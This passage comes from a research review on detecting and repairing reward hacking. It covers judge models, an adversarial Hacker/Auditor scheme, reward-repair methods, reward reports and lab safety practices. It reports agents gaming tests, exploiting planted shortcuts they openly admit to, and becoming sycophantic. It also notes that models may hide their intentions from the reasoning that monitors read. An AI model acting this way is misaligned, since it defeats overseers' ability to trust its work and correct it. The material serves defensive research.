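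One of those two harder datasets is TRACE, from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. It has 517 coding sessions, of which 249 contain no hack, and covers 54 kinds of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, including the user's messages and the tool outputs. Three engineers then labelled them and rejected about 19% of the original batch.

The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it compared sessions in a group. The paper defines these scores as macro F1, the average of an F1 score for hacked sessions and one for clean sessions, though it sometimes describes them as the share of hacks detected. Flagging sessions by coin toss would score about 50% on the full set, so the best judge was no better than guessing when it read sessions individually. The models date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer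 ones may do better.

Every judge did better when it read sessions in groups. When Claude Opus 4.5 read sessions one at a time, it made no false accusations but missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it read them in groups of ten. Judges also identified the type of hack more accurately when more of the sessions in a group were clean. Comparing sessions may therefore work poorly late in training, when most of them contain the same hack. A developer could add some sessions from an earlier checkpoint so that the judge has clean ones for comparison.

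The judges were much better at detecting mechanical hacks, such as edited tests, than hacks that can be recognised only by understanding what the user wanted. They also often wrongly classified hacks as legitimate when the user in the session had accepted the work or the agent had openly admitted to taking a shortcut.

### When two judges agree

Agents admit to taking shortcuts quite often. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build prediction models from tables of data. Each task contained a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on a hidden one. In one task, the same users appeared in the training data and the public test, so the agent could look up a user's past results, but the hidden test had only new users.

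Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, classified an average of 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. In 59% of the runs that both classified as hacks, the agent described the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid, but submitted the solution anyway. A judge that treats such statements as evidence against reward hacking would miss many of these runs.

The two judges agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.872. They agreed least on a task with random labels, where no honest method could reliably beat 50% on new data. They disagreed there about which scores were too high to be luck, and kappa fell to 0.52.

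Prasad and colleagues then compared the judges with 31 labels from people who had not seen the judges' verdicts. After they removed unclear cases, each judge matched the human label on 19 of the remaining 25 runs (76%). The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 57% to 89%. Because they deliberately chose difficult runs, this is not an estimate of the judges' accuracy on ordinary ones.

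The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25 annotated runs, and their shared verdict matched the human label on 18 of those. These figures are consistent only if each judge also matched the human label on one of the other two runs. Each judge therefore differed from the human label on six runs, and five of those were the same for both judges. If their errors had been independent, we would expect them to share only one or two. According to the paper, the sample concentrated on cases where the judges disagreed, but by this count it contains only two.

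The human reviewers may have been wrong about those five runs. The judges had detailed instructions, for instance that reading the public test's answers didn't count as hacking unless it shaped the submitted solution. They also saw the score on the hidden test, which is strong evidence about whether the agent cheated. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between judges as proof. A third judge, GLM-5.2, agreed with the other two on 96.4% and 93.5% of all runs, and it might well have made many of the same errors.

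### Training an exploiter against a detector

The judges described so far can only detect reward exploits that an agent happens to find. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model, called the Hacker, to exploit a learned reward model. The reward model stays fixed while the Hacker learns to write answers that score highly. A small network called the Auditor learns to recognise exploits, and the Hacker loses reward when the Auditor catches one.

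The Auditor doesn't read the answer itself. It reads the reward model's *activations*, the list of numbers the network calculates just before it gives a score, and estimates the probability A that the answer is genuinely good. Its examples of good answers are ones that people preferred. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, so the method filters them with the score

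$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the one people preferred, as a multiple of the gap in score between the preferred and rejected answers. C compares two directions in activation space, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. C is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so that G is (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2. If C is 0.1, S is 1.8, and the Hacker's answer scored high for reasons that have little to do with what people liked. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.2, and the Hacker's answer is probably just better.

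The finished Auditor then adjusts the reward in ordinary training:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where γ sets how severe the adjustment is. With γ = 1, a suspicious answer with a score of 0.9 and an A of 0.1 gets only 0.09, while an honest one with a score of 0.6 and an A of 0.9 gets 0.54. (This works only for positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a small number raises it.)

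The table gives the results for one of three models, Llama-3.1-8B. *Sycophancy* here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and *code gaming* means exploiting the visible tests.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
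| Programs that pass held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the increase in sycophancy and code gaming without making the programs worse, but code gaming was still nearly five times as common as before training. GPT-4 labelled which programs counted as gaming, so the result also depends on the accuracy of its labels.

The method can discover exploits that nobody has described, but it depends on sound human preferences. If the people who compared the original answers liked flattery, the direction from rejected to preferred answers points partly towards flattery, and a flattering exploit can pass the filter. The method also doesn't apply directly to a reward written as code, like the parcel robot's, because it has no activations to read.

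A judge can become less reliable once its verdicts are part of the training signal. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a judge's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work during training. Developers who train on a judge's verdicts therefore need a separate check that is not part of the reward, such as human review.

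### People and software compared

None of these studies tests people and software on the same random sample of unseen cases and scores both against an independent answer, so any comparison has to draw on separate results. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* comes closest. It compares models with people and reports that people did well on both mechanical and subtler hacks, but human engineers also supplied the correct answers, which favours people. BaitBench also judges the models against human labels.

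Automated auditing covers more runs than human review and costs less. Three model judges classified all 1,258 BaitBench runs, while people labelled 31. In CHERRL, the log-reading agent cost about 5 cents per training run. TRACE's engineers earned 20 dollars an hour, so 5 cents would pay for about nine seconds of their time. Even the most expensive auditor in the CHERRL comparison, Claude Code with an Opus model, cost 1.56 dollars, which would pay for less than five minutes. These prices don't include building the auditor or having people check what it flags.

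It is harder to say whether people or models are better at finding unfamiliar faults. The CHERRL agent noticed that the model was overusing words like "empower" without being given a list of suspicious words. Quan and colleagues trained judges with one dataset left out at a time, and the training helped on five of the six left-out datasets. But every benchmark consists of hacks that someone already knew about or asked a model to invent. Hodoscope's developers recognised an exploit that a model judge missed until they described it to the judge, and METR's staff found new hacks by reading transcripts. These human successes suggest that people are better at noticing something new, but nobody has counted the unfamiliar faults that people overlooked.

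Automated auditors are not clearly more consistent than human reviewers. When a judge read the TRACE sessions three times, its verdicts agreed about 90% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.795, compared with 0.776 among the engineers who decided whether a session contained a hack. Some automated auditors are far less consistent. In repeated trials on four CHERRL runs, the step-by-step monitor's estimates had a standard deviation of about 164 steps, compared with about 8 for the log-reading agent. Small changes to the input can also affect a judge's performance. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from the input, one judge's AUROC rose from 77.9% to 84.9% and another's fell from 97.7% to 95.0%.

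People tend to share blind spots with one another, and so do models. On TRACE, models from three different companies agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, about as often as a single model agreed with itself. Adding two other models therefore seems to have provided little more variety than rerunning the first. People's errors also overlap, as the programmers' similar tests showed, and a misleading camera angle can fool both people and models. A second reviewer, whether a person or a model, therefore helps most when it has different information from the first.

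### Dividing the work

In the most common arrangement, which METR used for its software tasks, a model judge flags suspicious cases and a person makes the final decision. If 100 of 10,000 trajectories contained hacks, a judge with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's false-alarm rate would flag at most about 318 for a person to read. Most of those would be false alarms, but the hacks that the judge misses are a bigger problem because the reviewer never sees them.

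Another option is to have two judges read every run and have people review the runs on which the judges disagree. In BaitBench, the two judges disagreed on 81 of the 1,258 runs, a manageable number to read. But if both judges were wrong about 5% of the other 1,177 runs, about 59 errors would remain. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the runs on which the judges agree. At that error rate, a sample of 59 runs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error.

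For a long training run, a log-reading agent can estimate when the behaviour changed, and a person can then read answers from before and after that point to identify the fault. This division suits the CHERRL agent, which was good at finding when the change happened but sometimes misidentified the cause. Hodoscope divides the work similarly, and its ranking greatly reduced how much people had to read before confirming a first case.

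Judges can also show a reviewer where to look. For exploits directly visible in the submitted code, Prasad and colleagues found that the lines the judges quoted made up a median of only 8.7% of the program. On the task with random labels, the evidence was spread over about half of the agent's steps, so a short excerpt would have been much less useful. Prasad and colleagues didn't test whether these quotations help people find hacks.

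In the studies of AI assistance described earlier, people corrected fewer of a model's errors after seeing its output. A reviewer should therefore record a verdict on the random sample before seeing the judge's, and use the judge's notes only for the flagged cases.

The studies measure judges' error rates, reading effort and agreement, but none compares a complete arrangement of this kind with people or software working alone. A developer could make that comparison by planting known faults in some training runs, as CHERRL does, and mixing in clean ones. One group of reviewers would get only the logs, another would also get the automated auditor's findings, and the auditor would work alone on the same logs. The developer could then compare how many planted faults each found and how many clean runs each flagged.

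## Repairing the reward and deciding whether it is fit to use

Once a review traces a fault to the reward function, the designer has to change it. The new reward may describe a different task from the one the designer meant, or it may suit one learning algorithm and work badly with others. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how often each happens.

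They first surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error. Eighteen had judged it by watching the trained agent, but only two had scored example trajectories, which is the most direct way to check whether a reward ranks behaviour correctly. Seven had caught the agent using a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

### Rewards that suit one learner

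The experiments use Hungry-Thirsty, the grid game in which Muslimani and colleagues later tested their coefficient. Food is in one corner, water is in another, and walls block some moves. The agent has 200 steps. Eating stops its hunger for one step, but it can't eat while thirsty. After drinking, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

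Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 of these rewards with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, with ten agents for each reward and setting. They ranked the rewards by the task metric, changed one setting of the algorithm, and ranked them again. They also compared the rankings of 107 rewards written by experts under four algorithms.

| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
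| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

How well a reward worked with one learner was therefore almost no guide to how well it would work with another. Some of this is expected, because a different discount factor can change which behaviour has the highest return, and averages over ten agents are noisy, which pushes correlations towards zero. But Booth and colleagues retrained the most extreme cases another 1,000 times and the differences remained. With one reward, agents averaged about 47 steps without hunger per game when the discount factor was 0.8, and about 6 when it was 0.99.

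### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same game. They call the participants experts, though 29 of the 30 were students, mostly doctoral, who had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course on it. The participants could plot the task metric and the return, see where the agent spent its time, and watch it play. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All but one participant added hints about how to play, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

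To check the final rewards, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each one and compared its score on the task metric with the best possible score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task, so better training would not have helped.

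Most participants submitted a faulty reward, even though they had most of the tools a reviewer would want. One likely reason is that the corners changed only when participants trained a new agent. Someone who happened to get easy layouts could watch the agent play well and never see the layout in which the reward failed.

The second finding is that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfit their reward to an algorithm or its settings. These 22 had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. When Booth and colleagues trained agents with the algorithm DDQN, a reward that one of the 15 had tried gave about 28 steps without hunger per game, but the one this participant later submitted gave 0.2.

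However, the criterion for overfitting was easy to meet. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had tried beat their final one, on any of three algorithms, by an average of four steps per 200-step game. With several rewards, three algorithms and only ten training runs for each combination, some people would probably have met it by chance. The 53% is the more reliable of the two figures because it doesn't depend on how well any agent learned.

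### Judging steps instead of returns

Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said as they worked, and found a common cause for the faulty rewards. Most of them (83%) rated each situation by how good it seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over a run. Two of their rewards show the problem:

| | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
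| The task metric as a reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Participant P25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Participant P23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst, which sounds sensible. But suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent is lucky enough to go 15 steps before it gets thirsty. It walks for nine steps at 0.3, eats for six at 1 and walks back for nine at −1, so the trip returns

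$$9(0.3) + 6(1) + 9(-1) = -0.3$$

If the agent had kept drinking for those 24 steps, it would have received 24 × 0.3 = 7.2. The best policy under P25's reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat. P23 recognised this danger and said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go". Yet P23's own reward, shown in the table, gives 0.5 for that state, and it fails when the food and water are far apart.

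The study covers only one game, and Booth and colleagues point out that a real designer often has no exact task metric to check against. They advise defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm that the designer can adjust to speed up training. A reviewer can then use the first version to judge policies trained on the second.

### Repairing the parcel robot

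The same mistake is easy to make when repairing a reward. To stop the parcel robot from re-dropping, a designer who thinks one step at a time might subtract 5 from the usual 10 for each repeated drop. This penalty is too small, even though it makes a repeated drop worth half as much as a delivery. The robot makes 114 repeated drops, so its return is 10 + 114 × 5 − 60 = 520, compared with 140 for delivering parcels as intended. The penalty would have to exceed about 8.3 before delivering parcels as intended had the higher return.

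Rewarding only the first drop of each parcel, the repair suggested at the start, avoids this calculation. The exploit then has a return of −50, while delivering parcels as intended has a return of 140.

The repaired reward still has no component for damage, so a robot can get a higher return by throwing parcels into the bay, which is faster than setting them down. Suppose it delivers one every 20 seconds and breaks a third of them. It makes 30 first drops and gets a return of 240, although only 20 parcels arrive intact. If a broken parcel costs the company as much as two deliveries are worth, the designer can subtract 20 from the reward for each parcel the robot breaks.

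| Behaviour over 600 seconds | Intact parcels | Original reward | First drops only | First drops, and −20 per broken parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers a parcel every 30 seconds | 20 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Delivers 15, then re-drops the last one | 15 | 390 | 90 | 90 |
| Throws in a parcel every 20 seconds | 20 | 240 | 240 | 40 |
| Delivers one, then re-drops it | 1 | 1,090 | −50 | −50 |
| Stands still | 0 | −60 | −60 | −60 |

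Under the original reward, throwing scored much lower than re-dropping, so the robot might never have learned it. Closing the first loophole made throwing the highest-scoring behaviour in the table. A repair can therefore expose a fault that was already there, and a designer should expect the next policy to misbehave in a new way. The final reward function still has gaps. For example, it gives the same reward for every parcel, so the robot may fetch the nearest ones and leave an urgent one on a distant shelf.

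### Repair from marked trajectories

Some methods let a person point out bad behaviour and leave the change in the reward to software. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, describe one called ITERS. It repeats the following steps during training:

1. Train the agent for 10,000 or 20,000 steps.
2. Show the user the ten trajectories with the highest returns.
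3. Let the user mark any stretch of unwanted behaviour and explain the objection by naming a feature, an action or a rule.
4. Generate 10,000 variations of each marked stretch, keeping what the explanation mentions and randomising the rest.
5. Train a network to recognise the unwanted behaviour, and subtract its output from the reward in the next round.

The reward at step t becomes

$$r_t = R_{\text{env}}(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, R_s(\text{the last few steps})$$

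Here $R_{\text{env}}$ is the original reward, λ sets the strength of the correction, and $R_s$ is the network's prediction of how many times the user has marked behaviour like this. The penalty therefore grows if the user keeps objecting. (Gajcin and colleagues print a plus sign in this formula but describe the term as a penalty.)

ITERS was tested on three faulty rewards. In a small grid world, the agent received −1 for each step forward, +1 for reaching the goal and 0 for turning. Walking to a goal four steps away would give a total of about −3, so the agent turned on the spot for ever. The other two rewards omitted something the user cared about.

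| Task | What the reward left out | What the user marked | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | A cost for turning | Four turns in a row | 3 |
| Motorway driving | A cost for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 123.33 |
| Stock management | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 4.34 |

With the best value of λ, the agents behaved much like agents trained on the correct reward. For driving, Gajcin and colleagues compared the number of lane changes because overall scores hardly differed. Driving needed far more marks because situations vary continuously and a car can weave between lanes in many ways.

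A person would have more work than these numbers suggest. ITERS showed ten trajectories per round for up to 50 rounds, so someone might have to watch 500 clips to make three marks. The user in these experiments was a program that applied a fixed rule and always recognised the fault. Gajcin and colleagues chose λ by hand and could identify the best value because they had the correct reward for comparison. The choice mattered because a weak correction left the fault in place, and in the grid world the strongest one slowed learning.

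Much of the repair also comes from the users' explanations. A user who can write a rule such as "more than five orders in a week" could probably add a penalty for it directly to the reward, and the resulting reward would be easier to check than a network. ITERS seems more useful when someone can point to the relevant feature, such as the car's position across the road, but can't say exactly what is wrong with it. Gajcin and colleagues haven't yet tested it with real users.

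### Repair from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask less of the reviewer, who only has to say which of two trajectories is better. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the hand-written reward and adds a learned correction g:

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

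In each round, the software trains a policy on the current reward. It then pairs that policy's trajectories with ones from a *reference policy*, which might be an older controller or an imitation of human behaviour. The reference policy must be different enough to provide a contrast, but it need not be good. The software uses the person's choices to update g, then begins the next round.

Many corrections would fit the same choices. If a person prefers the honest parcel robot (140) to the one that re-drops (1,090), the software could add 1,000 to the first return or take 1,000 from the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour the second, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too generous to some behaviour. They fit g by minimising

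$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big]}_{\text{pairs the written reward ranks correctly}} + \lambda_2 \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]}_{\text{the other pairs}}$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, which is small when the corrected reward matches the person's preferences. The next term discourages changes where the written reward was already right. The last term discourages changes to the reward of the better trajectory in a misranked pair, so the correction falls mainly on the worse one. Both weights shrink over time so that enough evidence can override these assumptions.

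Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on a small gardening game and on three of the tasks that Pan and colleagues used: merging traffic, COVID rules and insulin. They reversed the debatable choice in the insulin task, so that the written reward was for low cost and the true one for the patient's health. After two updates, their method did better than every alternative on three of the four tasks, and on traffic it matched learning a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat the alternatives on all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policy on each. When they replaced the loss above with the standard one, performance was lower and less stable.

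The final policy is also proven to do at least as well as the reference policy, but only with unlimited data and error-free judgements. If the reference policy is poor, the final policy could meet this guarantee and still be poor.

No people took part here either, because a program generated all the preferences from the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues averaged the results over only three seeds. Each preference compared two complete runs, each 5,760 steps long in the insulin task. A real reviewer could judge such a pair only from a summary, and would miss whatever it left out. The repaired reward is also harder to inspect, because part of it is now a neural network.

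Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked whether the repair lasted. New policies trained on the finished reward with other seeds did well. Longer training gave equal or better results in the traffic and COVID tasks, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. A team that trained only for the original length would have considered the insulin reward repaired.

### Testing the new reward

The retest that takes the least work uses the failures that reviewers have already found. A designer can save each one, together with a demonstration of the right behaviour, and recalculate all the returns whenever the reward changes. If a reviewer ranks the five parcel robots in the order of the last table, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is 0 for the original reward, 0.6 after the first repair and 1 after the second. The coefficient is useful for tracking progress, but a reward should pass only if every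 known failure ranks below the demonstration. After the first repair, one failure still ranked above the demonstration.

Designers can also overfit to this test set. If they keep adjusting the weights until all the saved cases pass, the reward may handle only those cases. It helps if someone else holds back a few failures and scores them only at the end.

OpenAI has used past failures in a similar way to test a monitor. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model built for long tasks misbehaved during internal use in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures and added a monitor that could interrupt a session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had gone wrong. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions,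 and that those they missed were all of low severity. Its summary of the replay gives no rates, and the model's reward may still be misspecified even if a monitor stops the bad actions.

Saved trajectories can only show that the new reward handles old behaviour. To find out what it leads to now, the designer has to train new policies on it and vary the conditions:

| What to vary | What it can reveal |
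|---|---|
| Random seed | A loophole that only some training runs find |
| Algorithm and its settings | A reward that suits only one learner |
| Layout or task | A reward that works only in easy cases, like those in Hungry-Thirsty |
| Length of training | A late decline, as in the insulin task |
| Size of the agent | Faults that stronger agents find and weaker ones miss |

If a new policy does badly on the task metric, the designer can rerun the demonstration test to find out whether the reward or the learning is at fault.

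The new policies also need human review, preferably by people who didn't find the original fault. Those who found it will tend to check whether it has gone, while newcomers are more likely to notice a new one, such as parcels flying through the air. The reviewers shouldn't know which clips come from the repaired reward. Mixing in a few clips of known failures shows how many they catch. If they find no fault, they need to have watched about 300 clips to rule out, with 95% confidence, one that occurs in 1% of runs.

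### Recording the decision

No retest can cover everything, so someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and other people should be able to see the reasons. Reward Reports are a proposed format for recording those reasons. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) recommends that designers write down which kinds of feedback the system uses, which metrics they considered, why they thought the reward and the rest of the specification were appropriate, and what would make them update the report. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes a six-section form, with one section on performance metrics and possible failures and another on the outside organisations the system will affect and how it will remain accountable to them.

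Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* why existing documents aren't enough. A model card, the usual summary of a trained model, doesn't record why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected from it or what evidence would prove them wrong. Gilbert and colleagues also want reward reports to stay in use after deployment, because a system's effects can change as people respond to it and developers retrain it. They wrote sample reports for a Meta chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller.

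The format is mainly a set of questions, and it doesn't say how much evidence is enough to proceed. A team has to set that standard itself, ideally before it sees the results. For the parcel robot, a record that combines these questions with the retest might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Carries undamaged parcels to the bay and leaves them there |
| Reward | +10 for a parcel's first drop, −20 for a broken parcel, −0.1 per second |
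| Reason for the weights | A broken parcel costs as much as two deliveries are worth |
| Known failures | Re-dropping and throwing, with saved runs and their returns under each version |
| Retraining | Algorithms, seeds, layouts and the longest run tried |
| Human review | Who watched, how many random clips, and what the video couldn't show |
| Outcomes without a price | Urgent parcels left until last, blocked aisles |
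| Limits of approval | Warehouses with layouts and parcels like those tested |
| Reasons to review again | A larger network, longer training, a new type of parcel |
| Decision | Who approved it, and any objections |

A record of approval that doesn't state which settings it covers can hide faults, because a reward that is sound in one setting can be faulty in another. In Hungry-Thirsty, 11 of the 30 final rewards were good enough when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but not when they were in opposite ones.

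### What laboratories say they do

Developers of large language models have begun to describe their decisions in terms of *safety cases*. A safety case, an idea from safety-critical industries, is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A safety case for a reward function would have to link the claim that the function no longer favours known hacks to the tests that support it.

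*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, summarises the reinforcement learning guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026. To avoid rewarding hacks, the guidelines recommend that developers have both AI agents and people check the training data, and tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They advise against showing automated graders the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might learn to leave its intentions out of the reasoning that monitors rely on. They also recommend storing transcripts in a form that nobody can alter. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. These are recommendations, so they don't show how much of its own training data OpenAI has had people check.

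Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it ran smaller ones to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. This order is sensible because a fault in a small run is a good reason not to start a large one, though a small run without faults is much weaker evidence about the larger model.

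In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had to pass an alignment evaluation before more of its staff could use it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), each model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. The company says it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. It also says an internal advisory group may review its decisions and a board committee may oversee them, which leaves open how many decisions either body sees.

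Anthropic's August account of its training environments, described earlier, deals more directly with faulty rewards. Anthropic requires a certificate for each repaired environment, which is the closest of these practices to a formal decision that a reward is fit to use.

### What outsiders have checked

All of these descriptions come from the companies themselves, though outsiders have checked some related matters, including security. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 22 October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had tightened its security before restarting training on 1 October, so its own checks had not found everything. But a security test does not show whether the reward is right, because a well-isolated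 model can still be learning from a bad one.

METR reviewed how o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol behaved in METR's own tasks, so it could only infer what their training had rewarded. Rajan did audit graders and training trajectories, but for a public benchmark and an open coding agent. An outsider would need a company's grading code, its saved failures and a sample of its training trajectories to check its rewards in the same way.
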